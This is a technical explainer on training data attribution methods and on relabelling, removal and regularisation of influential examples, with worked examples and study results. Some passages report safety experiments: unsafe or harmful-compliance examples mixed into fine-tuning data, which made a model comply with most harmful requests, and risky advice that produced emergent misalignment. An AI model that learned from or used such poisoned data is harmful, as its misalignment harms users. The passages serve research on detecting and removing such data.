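# Changing influential training data instead of removing it: relabelling, synthetic examples and attribution-guided regularisation

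## How training data attribution works and what can be done with its scores

Training data attribution methods score each training example by how much it affects a chosen behaviour of the trained model. That behaviour can be narrow, such as the error on one test image, or broad, such as how readily a chatbot declines questions that have no known answer. The main tool, the influence function, comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, where it was used to find single data points that dominated a fitted line. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists current uses of attribution, including data selection, tracing facts to their sources, and both attacks on training data and defences against them.

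Attribution scores are used to identify harmful examples, meaning those whose presence in the training data is estimated to worsen the chosen quantity. The usual response is to delete such an example or multiply its loss by some number, neither of which changes its content. Alternatives are to give the example a new label or answer, edit its input, add a generated example alongside it, or keep it and constrain how the model learns from it.

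A harmful training example may have nothing wrong with it in the everyday sense. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for training examples that made language models less likely to abstain from answering unanswerable questions. One example from the harmful end of their ranking was a polite comparison of two musical works that a user had asked about.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

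A model is, for these purposes, a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. A training example $z=(x,y)$ pairs an input $x$ with a target $y$, and the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how far the model's output for $x$ is from $y$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

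The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ lists how fast the loss on $z$ rises as each parameter rises. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, but the individual gradients usually do not, so training on one example alone would still move the parameters.

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A small change to the training data can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss curves gently, but only slightly where it curves sharply. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as measuring how much the other training points resist the removal of one.

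Two training procedures for language models recur in the literature on interventions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with answers. The loss on a prompt $x$ with answer $y$ is

$$L(z,\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. It counts only the answer, so the prompt sets the context and the answer carries the lesson.

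Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on examples that each contain a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. Let $m(\theta)$ be the increase in the accepted answer's log-probability minus the increase in the rejected answer's, both measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, so training increases $m(\theta)$. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) represents the same data as two answers and a label $c=\pm1$ that marks the better one. Preference switching, which swaps the accepted and rejected answers, amounts to flipping the sign of $c$.

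### The influence function

The direct way to learn what an example does is to train again without it. With millions of examples nobody can afford that, and so Koh and Liang ask a smaller question: how would the parameters move if one example counted slightly more? Put an extra weight $\epsilon$ on $z$ and let $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$. At this new minimum the total gradient is zero:

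$$0=\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon).$$

Write $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ for the movement and expand the right-hand side around the old minimum, keeping only terms of first order in $\epsilon$. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ drops out, because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum. What remains is $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx0$, and therefore

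$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

For any quantity $f(\theta)$ that one can differentiate, the chain rule turns this movement into the influence of $z$ on $f$:

$$\mathcal I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Here, positive influence means that more weight on the example raises $f$. Harmful examples therefore have positive influence if $f$ is the loss on test data, but negative influence if $f$ scores a behaviour that the developers want. Koh and Liang follow this convention, as do Luo and colleagues. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) use positive influence to always mean improvement, so readers have to check the sign convention in each paper.

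Each training example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing it corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, and the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal I_f(z)/n$. This prediction extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change in the example's weight to its complete deletion.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum and that training has reached it. Large neural networks meet neither condition, and their Hessian may have directions of zero or negative curvature, which makes the inverse undefined or useless. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes the standard fix, which is to replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant to its diagonal (damping). Researchers disagree about how well the resulting estimate matches actual retraining in large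 models.

### Cheaper relatives

The Hessian also requires the most computation. For a model with $p$ parameters, it has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Most later methods either approximate the Hessian or do without it.

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates a network's curvature one layer at a time. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output, so EK-FAC approximates the layer's curvature by combining two smaller matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the output gradients do. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each of these matrices has a million entries, while the layer's full curvature matrix has a trillion. Inverting the two smaller matrices is enough to invert their combination. The eigenvalue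 correction then re-estimates the curvature along each direction from actual gradients. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to compute influence in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models in earlier applications had 300 million.

TracIn drops the Hessian altogether. One step of gradient descent on $z$ with step size $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which lowers the loss on a test example $z'$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z',\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these dot products over the course of training, in practice over a handful of saved checkpoints:

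$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z',\theta_i).$$

A positive score here means that the example lowered the loss, the reverse of the sign rule above. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

Statisticians have long had an accurate formula for the effect of deleting one training point from logistic regression, a basic two-class classifier. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) adapts this formula to neural networks. It treats a network as though it were linear in its parameters near their trained values, so that gradients serve as input features, and shrinks those features by random projection. In the paper's tests on two standard benchmarks, TRAK could match a method that needs thousands of training runs, using between a hundredth and a thousandth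 of the computing time.

Activation similarity compares a model's internal activations and needs no gradients with respect to the parameters. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) run the accepted and rejected answers of a DPO pair through the model as it was before DPO and average the activations over each answer. The difference between the two averages is a direction in activation space that represents what the pair teaches. They build a second direction in the same way from the model's responses, after and before training, to prompts where its behaviour changed. They score the pair by the cosine similarity of the two directions. Retraining tests support this method, as does the observation that many behaviours correspond to roughly straight directions in activation space, but no derivation links the score to the effect of removing or altering the pair.

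### Interventions as changes to the objective

Minimising the total loss $\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$ gives the same parameters as minimising the average, and each intervention amounts to adding a term to that total. Let $z=(x,y)$ be the flagged example.

| Intervention | Term to add to the total loss |
|---|---|
| Removal | $-L(x,y)$ |
| Reweighting by a factor $w$ | $(w-1)\,L(x,y)$ |
| Relabelling, response rewriting or preference switching | $L(x,y')-L(x,y)$ |
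| Editing the input | $L(x',y)-L(x,y)$ |
| Adding a synthetic counterpart $z'$ | $L(z')$ |
| Attribution-guided regularisation | $\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ |

In response rewriting, $y'$ is an entirely new answer to the same prompt, and in preference switching, it is the same pair of answers with the order reversed. The penalty $\Omega$ can take many forms, and it is attribution-guided when its shape or strength depends on the scores.

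The derivation of the influence function never relied on the extra term being the loss of an existing example. For any added term $A(\theta)$ the same steps give a movement of about $-\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla A(\hat\theta)$. For a replacement of $z$ by $z'$ this becomes

$$\Delta\approx-\frac1n H^{-1}\big(\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big).$$

Replacing an example subtracts its old gradient and adds a new one, while removing or reweighting it only scales the old gradient. Reweighting the original example can't in general reproduce the effect of a new answer, because the new gradient can point in a different direction. With many classes, for instance, removing a mislabelled example stops it from pushing the model towards the wrong label, and the rest of the data determines how the model chooses among the others. Relabelling does the same but also pushes the model towards a particular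 alternative.

Koh and Liang note that the formula does not require $z'$ to resemble $z$. The derivation moves a little weight from the old example to the new one, and this can be done gradually even when the examples are discrete, such as words or class labels. For inputs that can change by small amounts, such as images, the difference of gradients simplifies further to a derivative with respect to the input. This derivative gives the direction in which a small edit to the pixels would change $f$ the most.

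An example's influence score is not enough to predict the effect of replacing it, because the score includes the original example's gradient but not the replacement's. Luo and colleagues say this explicitly, and they use influence to choose which examples to rewrite, not to predict the effect of rewriting them.

Replacement and reweighting generally differ in direction, except when labels are binary. In logistic regression, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the current label. The gradients for the current and opposite labels lie on the same line, so flipping the label has $1/(1-p)$ times the estimated effect of removing the example. The same factor applies to switching a DPO pair, with $p=\sigma(\beta m)$. If the model has not learned the pair, $p=0.5$ and switching it has twice the estimated effect of removing it. At $p=0.9$ the factor is ten. Switching a well-learned pair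 therefore has a large estimated effect even though removing it has little, but such a large extrapolation may be inaccurate.

Switching the answers in a pair, unlike rewriting them, cannot supply a good answer that the pair lacks. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) observes that the DPO loss has no explicit gradient towards good answers that are missing from the comparisons. If both answers in a pair are poor, switching them only teaches the model to prefer the other poor one.

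### A worked example

A simple example is a model with a single number $\theta$, fitted to the data with loss $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$. The data are 2, 2, 2 and 10, where the 10 is a recording error for 2. The best fit is the mean, 4. There, the gradients $\theta-y$ are 2, 2, 2 and $-6$, which sum to zero, and the curvature $H$ of the average loss is 1.

For removal, the influence function subtracts the gradient of $-6$ and predicts a movement of $-\frac14\times6=-1.5$, from 4 to 2.5. The true answer is 2. For relabelling, the gradient at the current fit changes from $-6$ to $4-2=2$, a difference of 8. The predicted movement is $-\frac14\times8=-2$, which gives exactly the right answer, 2. The table also shows the other interventions. The one in the last row adds the penalty $\frac{4}{2}(\theta-2)^2$ to the total loss.

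| Intervention | Exact fit | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Remove the 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Halve its weight | 3.14 | 3.25 |
| Relabel it as 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add one clean copy (a fifth value, 2) | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Penalty of strength 4 towards 2 | 3 | 2 |

These errors arise because the influence function holds the curvature fixed at its old value. Removing or downweighting an example reduces the curvature, so the estimate is too small, while adding an example or a penalty increases the curvature, so the estimate is too large. Relabelling changes the target but not the curvature, so with a squared loss the estimate is exact. TRAK's removal formula, which comes from logistic regression, corrects for the lost curvature by dividing by one minus the example's share of it. In this case the share is one quarter, so the corrected estimate is $1.5/(1-\frac14)=2$, which equals the true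 movement. In a neural network the curvature also changes as the parameters move, so the relabelling estimate is no longer exact.

For this loss, a penalty of strength 4 towards 2 is equivalent to adding four clean copies. Adding $k$ copies brings the fit to $2+8/(4+k)$, so dilution moves the fit closer to the correct value of 2 but never reaches it. Dilution also handles large errors badly. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that one outlier can shift a least-squares fit without limit. If the bad value were 1,000, the fit would be 251.5. Halving its weight would reduce the fit to 144.6 and adding one clean copy would reduce it to 201.6, while removal and relabelling would both still give 2.

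Interventions usually change many examples at once, and Park and colleagues note that most attribution methods estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members. Suppose the data are 2, 2, 10 and 10, with both tens wrong, so that the fit is 6. Removing both tens changes the fit by $-4$, but the summed estimate is only $-2$. For relabelling both as 2, the summed estimate is $-4$, which is again exact.

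### Where removal and relabelling part

In the original example, removal and relabelling have the same result because the three remaining values already give the right answer. The results differ when the bad example is the only one of its kind.

In a simple example, a model has two parameters, $a$ for items of type A and $b$ for items of type B. The data contain three A items with value 2 and one B item, recorded as 10 although its true value is 5. The fit is $a=2$ and $b=10$. Relabelling the B item correctly gives $b=5$. Removing it leaves no data about $b$, so every value fits equally well and the result depends on where training started or on any general penalty applied to the parameters. Similarly, in fine-tuning, the model returns to its earlier behaviour on such prompts, which may or may not be acceptable.

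The influence score also fails to flag this item. The model fits it perfectly, so its gradient is $10-10=0$ and its influence on any quantity is zero, although it is the only source of the error in $b$. Deng and colleagues list this tendency, which they call a low-loss penalty, among the known weaknesses of influence functions. The replacement formula still works because the new gradient is 5, not zero, and it correctly predicts a movement of $-5$. But someone would need another reason to suspect the item before testing a replacement.

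Similarly, if the bad B item appears twice, removing one copy leaves $b$ at 10, whereas relabelling one copy lowers it to 7.5. Garima and colleagues criticise influence functions in general on the grounds that deleting one of several near copies is likely to change nothing, even when the copies together matter a great deal.

The same arithmetic counts against relabelling when the right label is uncertain. In the four-value example, an error in the new label shifts the fit by a quarter of the error's size. For the lone B item, it shifts the fit by the full amount. Relabelling can therefore improve most on removal in the same cases where a wrong label does the most damage.

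Sometimes neither relabelling nor removing influential examples is suitable. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using a dataset of about 20,000 patients in which 3 of the 24 children had returned. They then deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving 3 returns among 4 children, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Influence scores showed that the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times more influential than the next patient. Three of the four were harmful, but their records were correct. Relabelling those three would make the data false, and removing them would leave the model only one child to learn from. The problem is the 20 missing children, which only adding examples can fix.

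## The case for removing or reweighting influential examples

Influence functions estimate the effect of changing a training example's weight, so they apply most directly to removal and reweighting. If a developer predicts from the scores that deleting a hundred examples will lower the error on a test set, they can delete the examples, retrain and compare the actual error with the prediction. The scores alone don't predict the effect of relabelling or rewriting an example.

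Removing examples adds no new content, so it cannot introduce wrong labels or badly written answers. It is also easy to audit, because a reviewer needs only the original dataset and a list of deletions, whereas rewriting the data means someone has to check every new answer. The main drawback is that the model also misses whatever else it would have learned from the removed examples.

### Removing examples that hurt a minority group

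Some of the best results for removal come from classifiers that do badly on a subgroup. For example, if most of the old people in a set of photographs are men and most of the young people are women, a model trained on them to predict age may rely on gender and so misjudge the ages of old women and young men. The usual remedy, balancing, discards or reweights examples until all groups count equally. It requires a group label for every training example and can discard much of the data. *Better than Balancing* argues for using attribution to find and remove the examples that make a model rely on the misleading correlation. This needs no group labels for the training data and no extra settings to tune.

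Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, work out such a method in detail. They use a small validation set with group labels and compute TRAK scores for every training example. The score $\tau(g)_i$ is positive if training on example $i$ makes the model more confident in the right answers for group $g$. They combine the groups into one score,

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau(g)_i}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}},$$

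where $\ell_g$ is the original model's loss on group $g$. A group whose loss is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight, so the score favours the groups that the model handles worst without ignoring the others. They then delete every example with a negative score and retrain.

The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group for two tasks on photographs of celebrities (age and blond hair), one on birds against misleading backgrounds, and one on pairs of sentences. Group DRO is a training procedure that minimises the loss on the worst group.

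| Method | Needs group labels for training data | Age | Blond hair | Birds | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Attribution-guided removal | No | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Balancing by subsampling | Yes | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Balancing by reweighting | Yes | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

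Removal matched or beat both forms of balancing on all four tasks. On the age task, Jain and colleagues report that it beat balancing while deleting 2.4 times fewer examples. A second version needs no group labels. It treats the validation examples whose attribution scores differ most from the rest as a group, and it reached between 75.0% and 83.8%. The table has no control that removes the same number of examples at random, but random removal would leave the group proportions roughly unchanged, so it is unlikely to explain gains of this size. The method needs a lot of computation because the TRAK scores typically come from 100 models, each trained on half the data.

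### Giving rare examples more weight

*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same kind of bias by giving some examples more weight. It selects these examples by their self-influence, $\nabla L(z,\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the model had not trained on it. A mislabelled example usually scores high because nothing else in the data supports its label. Jung and colleagues reasoned that self-influence should also be high for examples that contradict a misleading correlation, such as a photo of a seagull in a desert when most seagulls in the data appear by the sea.

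At first, usually fewer than a quarter of the examples that self-influence selected on four image benchmarks were of the kind they wanted. A fully trained model has learned what seagulls look like as well as the background, so the desert seagull no longer stands out. They therefore computed the scores after only five passes through the data, when the model had mainly learned the background, and used a loss that emphasises easy examples. They took the 100 highest-scoring examples in each class from each of three differently initialised models and kept only those that all three selected. They then briefly fine-tuned the biased model on this set together with the remaining data. They report that this improved biased models, including some that other debiasing methods had already treated.

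A high self-influence score does not show whether an example should count for more or for less. The mislabelled photograph and the desert seagull can both score high, although a developer would want to delete the first and emphasise the second. The scores in D3M do show whether an example helps or hurts performance, because they measure its effect on validation examples with known labels and groups.

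### Removing unsafe examples from fine-tuning data

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that tests attribution in language models on practical tasks. For one task, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chat examples. They used each attribution method to rank the mixture by influence on a separate set of unsafe examples. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and would be about 0.01 or less for a random one. LESS, which compares gradient directions, scored 0.70 on a one-billion-parameter model and 0.63 on an eight-billion-parameter model.

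In the retraining test, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made the model safer. A similar test with facts used training examples in which names had been replaced consistently, for instance Microsoft with Google. Removing the examples that attribution methods flagged changed the model's factual predictions the most.

The rankings became much worse when the ordinary data also contained safe replies to unsafe requests. The scores for LESS fell to 0.52 and 0.37, because attribution methods misidentified many of these replies as unsafe examples. Deleting those replies would remove examples that teach a model to refuse. WildGuard, a language-model classifier that detects unsafe text directly, scored 0.83 without the safe replies and 0.82 with them.

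Jiao and colleagues found that using attribution to choose fine-tuning data for a target task, which gives every unselected example a weight of zero, worked no better than choosing at random. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on data selected by LESS, an attribution method, scored 60.0 on a general knowledge test, 59.5 on school mathematics and 64.2 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Training on random data instead gave average scores of 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6 across three selections.

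### What influence functions approximate in neural networks

The claim that influence scores predict the effect of removing an example depends on how well they match the results of retraining without it. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the scores with leave-one-out retraining, in which the model is trained again from scratch without one example. The two agreed well for logistic regression, but for five neural networks that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in test loss ranged from $-0.55$ to $0.45$.

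Bae and colleagues trace the mismatch to five sources. The three largest are not really errors, because they arise from a difference in what the two procedures measure:

- Retraining starts afresh and may reach a different minimum, while the influence function describes a small movement from the current parameters.
- Damping the curvature matrix acts as a penalty on moving away from those parameters.
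- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so part of the change after retraining can come from additional training and has nothing to do with the missing example.

The remaining two sources are the linear extrapolation and the approximate inversion of the curvature matrix. For most of the networks they were at least ten times smaller.

What the influence function does approximate, they argue, is the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at the end of training, whether or not training has converged. For the removal of $z$, the function gives the parameters that minimise

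$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta_s)-\frac1n L(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2.$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on example $i$ has moved from the trained model's prediction. For a squared loss, it is half the squared difference between the two predictions. The first term keeps predictions close to those of the trained model, the second raises the loss on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta_s$. The result is a version of the trained model that has partly unlearned $z$ and otherwise changed as little as possible.

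The one-parameter model with data 2, 2, 2 and 10 illustrates the difference. Suppose that training stopped at 5 instead of reaching 4, and that the damping constant $\lambda$ is 1. Retraining to the minimum without the 10 gives 2. The proximal Bregman response function solves

$$(\theta-5)-\tfrac14(\theta-10)+(\theta-5)=0,$$

which gives 4.29. The influence estimate is $5-\frac14\times\frac{5}{1+1}=4.375$. It is less than 0.1 away from the response function but more than 2 away from the retrained model.

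The digit classifiers showed the same pattern. The correlation between the influence estimates and the proximal Bregman response function was between 0.81 and 0.99. Agreement on the ranking of examples was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for one network, and choosing which examples to delete depends on that ranking.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions remain useful for tasks that do not depend on exact retraining, such as finding mislabelled examples. But the scores do not estimate the effect of deleting examples and retraining from scratch, which weakens the case for removal. The gap between the scores and that effect also grows with the share of the data removed, and practical interventions often delete several per cent at once. Averaging scores over many separately trained models, as in the D3M experiments, may make them depend less on where a single run ended.

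### Comparisons with other selectors in language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three influence-estimation methods on two chat models with seven billion parameters each. They fine-tuned the models on 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests, mixed with varying numbers of benign examples. For each harmful response from the fine-tuned models, they checked whether the training example ranked most influential was one of the 20.

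With 20 benign examples in the mixture, the three methods were right at least 92% of the time for Llama 2. With 230 benign examples, they were right between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, worse than the 8% expected from random choice. For Mistral, the other model, the range was 10% to 21%. Comparing the model's internal representations of the examples gave the right answer at least 96% of the time for both models, but this method still often missed most of the harmful set. The 20 examples it ranked highest for Mistral included, on average, only 16% of the harmful ones.

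This test assumes that the harmful examples were the most influential. They clearly mattered as a group, since the Llama 2 model complied with 90% of new harmful requests after training on the mixture, but with under 1% after training on benign examples alone. The assumption is less certain for individual examples, and it favours methods that match content. Li and colleagues also ran a more direct test on three other tasks by fine-tuning models only on the examples each method selected. Representation similarity selected better training data for classifying emotions and transforming sentences, while all methods did about equally well on arithmetic.

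One of their explanations is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Benign and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but had very different effects on safety. However, the two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, so the parameters had moved in different directions. Influence on a behaviour depends on direction, through the gradient of $f$, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether the scores can work.

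Luo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that removing or upweighting influence-selected examples has little advantage over doing the same to random ones. Its main experiments support a narrower claim, because they test neither intervention and have no matched random control. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee compared removal with a random control. They fine-tuned a version of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples, using low-rank adapters (a small set of additional trainable weights). They chose seven behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

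For each behaviour they ranked the training examples by several methods:

- EK-FAC influence.
- Activation similarity.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.
- A language-model judge that read each example.

They removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Targeted removal had a clear effect only on refusal. Phrases like "your feelings are valid" occurred in about 0.2% of the examples, yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use them less.

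To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on such advice can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too, which is called emergent misalignment. For each method, they removed 6,000 examples and retrained the model.

| Selector | Removed examples that were risky advice | Misaligned responses after retraining |
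|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC was only slightly better than chance. It removed more of the risky advice than activation similarity did, but left twice as many misaligned responses.

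### Wrong examples or wrong intervention

Luo and colleagues also found weak and inconsistent effects when they deleted influence-selected examples or doubled their weight. They point out that such results could mean either that attribution picks the wrong examples, or that it picks the right ones but changing their weight is the wrong intervention.

The two explanations imply different results when the selected examples are given new labels or answers. If attribution picks the wrong examples, these changes should do no better than the same changes to random examples. If weight changes are the problem, they should have a larger effect when made to the selected examples. A test therefore has to vary the selector and the intervention separately. A larger effect from rewriting than from removal would not distinguish the explanations, because new answers could change a model's behaviour wherever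 they appear in the data.

In the financial-advice experiment, removing all the risky examples eliminated the misaligned responses, so removal was effective and EK-FAC failed because it selected the wrong examples. The other OLMo results are harder to attribute to poor selection, since the judge that did so well on financial advice also failed to beat random removal for most behaviours.

Rosser and Lee also suggest that these behaviours may not come from any small set of fine-tuning examples. The model may have learned them before fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant style that almost any chat data brings out. When they trained the model only on coding problems, it still presented both sides and gave more politically liberal answers, but it did not refuse more often. This fits their finding that refusal was the only behaviour they could filter out. The explanation works less well for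 validation of feelings, which they could not filter out even though it was also weaker after coding-only training and they believe fine-tuning did teach it.

Editing training examples did not always help either. When Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from them, the retrained model used bold as often as before. If a behaviour comes from earlier training, deleting or editing fine-tuning examples may leave it intact, and a developer may have to add examples that teach the opposite.

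## The case for relabelling in classification

In classification, a wrong label usually has a definite correction. If someone has marked a spam email as legitimate, changing the label and deleting the email both remove the error, but changing the label also keeps the email as an example of spam. To relabel it, though, a developer must know the right label as well as find the wrong one.

Koh and Liang tested whether influence functions can find wrong labels for a person to correct. They took 4,147 training emails from the Enron1 spam dataset, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and trained a logistic regression classifier on the words in each email. A simulated reviewer then checked the emails in order of self-influence, highest first, and corrected any flipped labels. Over 40 repeats with different labels flipped, this order restored test accuracy with fewer checks than going by highest training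 loss or checking at random.

For logistic regression, a short formula explains how self-influence differs from training loss. If the model gives probability $p$ to the current label of an email with word counts $x$, the loss is $-\ln p$ and the self-influence is

$$(1-p)^2\,x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

Both are large when the model disagrees with the label. The factor $x^\top H^{-1}x$ is also large when the email is unusual, because few other emails constrain what the model learns from it. Self-influence therefore ranks unusual emails with doubtful labels above ordinary ones.

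The simulated reviewer always knew the original label, so the experiment tests how well influence selects examples, not how to choose new labels without a reviewer.

### Relabelling without a reviewer

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, replace the reviewer with a rule. Their method, RDIA, has four steps:

1. Train a model on all the data until it converges.
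2. Estimate the influence $\Phi(z)$ of each training example on the total loss over a small, clean validation set. Flag the examples whose score exceeds a threshold $\alpha$.
3. Give each flagged example a new label, computed from the model's own prediction for it.
4. Train again on the changed data.

The influence scores determine only which examples to relabel. Kong and colleagues contrast this with DUTI, an earlier method that finds the new labels by optimising the loss on trusted validation data.

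With two classes, the only possible new label is the other one. Let $p(\theta)$ be the model's probability for the current label. The old loss $-\ln p$ has gradient $-\nabla p/p$, and the new loss $-\ln(1-p)$ has gradient $\nabla p/(1-p)$. Relabelling therefore changes the total gradient by

$$\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}+\frac{\nabla p}{p}=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}=-\frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

Removing an example $z$ changes the gradient of the total training loss by $-\nabla L(z,\theta)$. For a binary classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, relabelling the example has $1/(1-p)$ times the estimated effect of removing it, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the current label. This is the same factor as for logistic regression. If removing an example should lower the validation loss, relabelling it should lower the loss further, by an additional $p/(1-p)$ times the gain from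 removal.

The theorem for two classes adds up these gains over all flagged examples. With $N$ training examples, it puts the loss after relabelling below the loss after removal by at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{N}\sum_{z\ \text{flagged}}\Phi(z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest value of $p/(1-p)$ among the flagged examples.

This guarantee is weakest for the clearest labelling mistakes. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.01, relabelling has 1.01 times the estimated effect of removal. The model already gives the right label a probability of 0.99, so training on that label changes it very little.

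When $p$, the probability the model gives the current label, is high, relabelling has a much larger effect than removal because removal does so little. In logistic regression, flipping a label changes the example's gradient by exactly $x$ or $-x$, while removing the example changes it by only $1-p$ times as much. Kong and colleagues consider harmful examples with a high $p$ especially damaging because the model has learned the wrong thing from them. But correct labels usually have a high $p$ too, so relabelling gains most over removal where the model's prediction gives the least reason to doubt the label. If the influence score is wrong about such an example, removing it does little harm, but flipping its label can do a lot.

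### The rule for more than two classes

With more classes, someone has to decide which of the other labels an example should get. RDIA avoids the decision by using a soft label, which gives a weight to every class. If the model's probabilities for the $K$ classes are $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and the current label is $m$, the new weights are

$$y'_m=0,\qquad y'_k=\frac{\ln(1-p_m)}{(K-1)\ln p_k}\quad\text{for }k\neq m.$$

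For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a current label of class 1, the new weights are 0, 0.37 and 0.26. They need not sum to one, because the aim is to make some use of harmful examples without finding their true labels. The formula makes the new loss, $-\sum_k y'_k\ln p_k$, equal to $-\ln(1-p_m)$, as in the two-class case, where the formula reduces to flipping the label.

The rule can give a weak label even when the model is confident of the answer. No weight can exceed $1/(K-1)$, which is one ninth for a ten-class problem. Suppose an example in a three-class problem is labelled class 1, and the model assigns the classes probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Class 2 is probably the right label, but the rule gives it a weight of only 0.25, whereas a human reviewer would give it 1.

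Kong and colleagues extend their theorem to this rule, but the proof has a gap. It shows that the new loss equals $-\ln(1-p_m)$ and then reuses the two-class formula for the gradient. The equality holds only at the parameters where the weights were computed, because RDIA computes the weights once, before retraining, and holds them fixed while the probabilities change. A fixed label can give the right loss at the start of retraining and still give the wrong gradient, which determines how the parameters change.

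The table shows the difference for the example with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It gives the gradient with respect to each class's score, and the model computes the probabilities from these scores. Training lowers scores with a positive gradient and raises those with a negative gradient.

| Loss | Class 1 (old label) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-p_1)$, as the theorem assumes | 0.70 | −0.47 | −0.23 |
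| Fixed weights 0, 0.37 and 0.26 | 0.44 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

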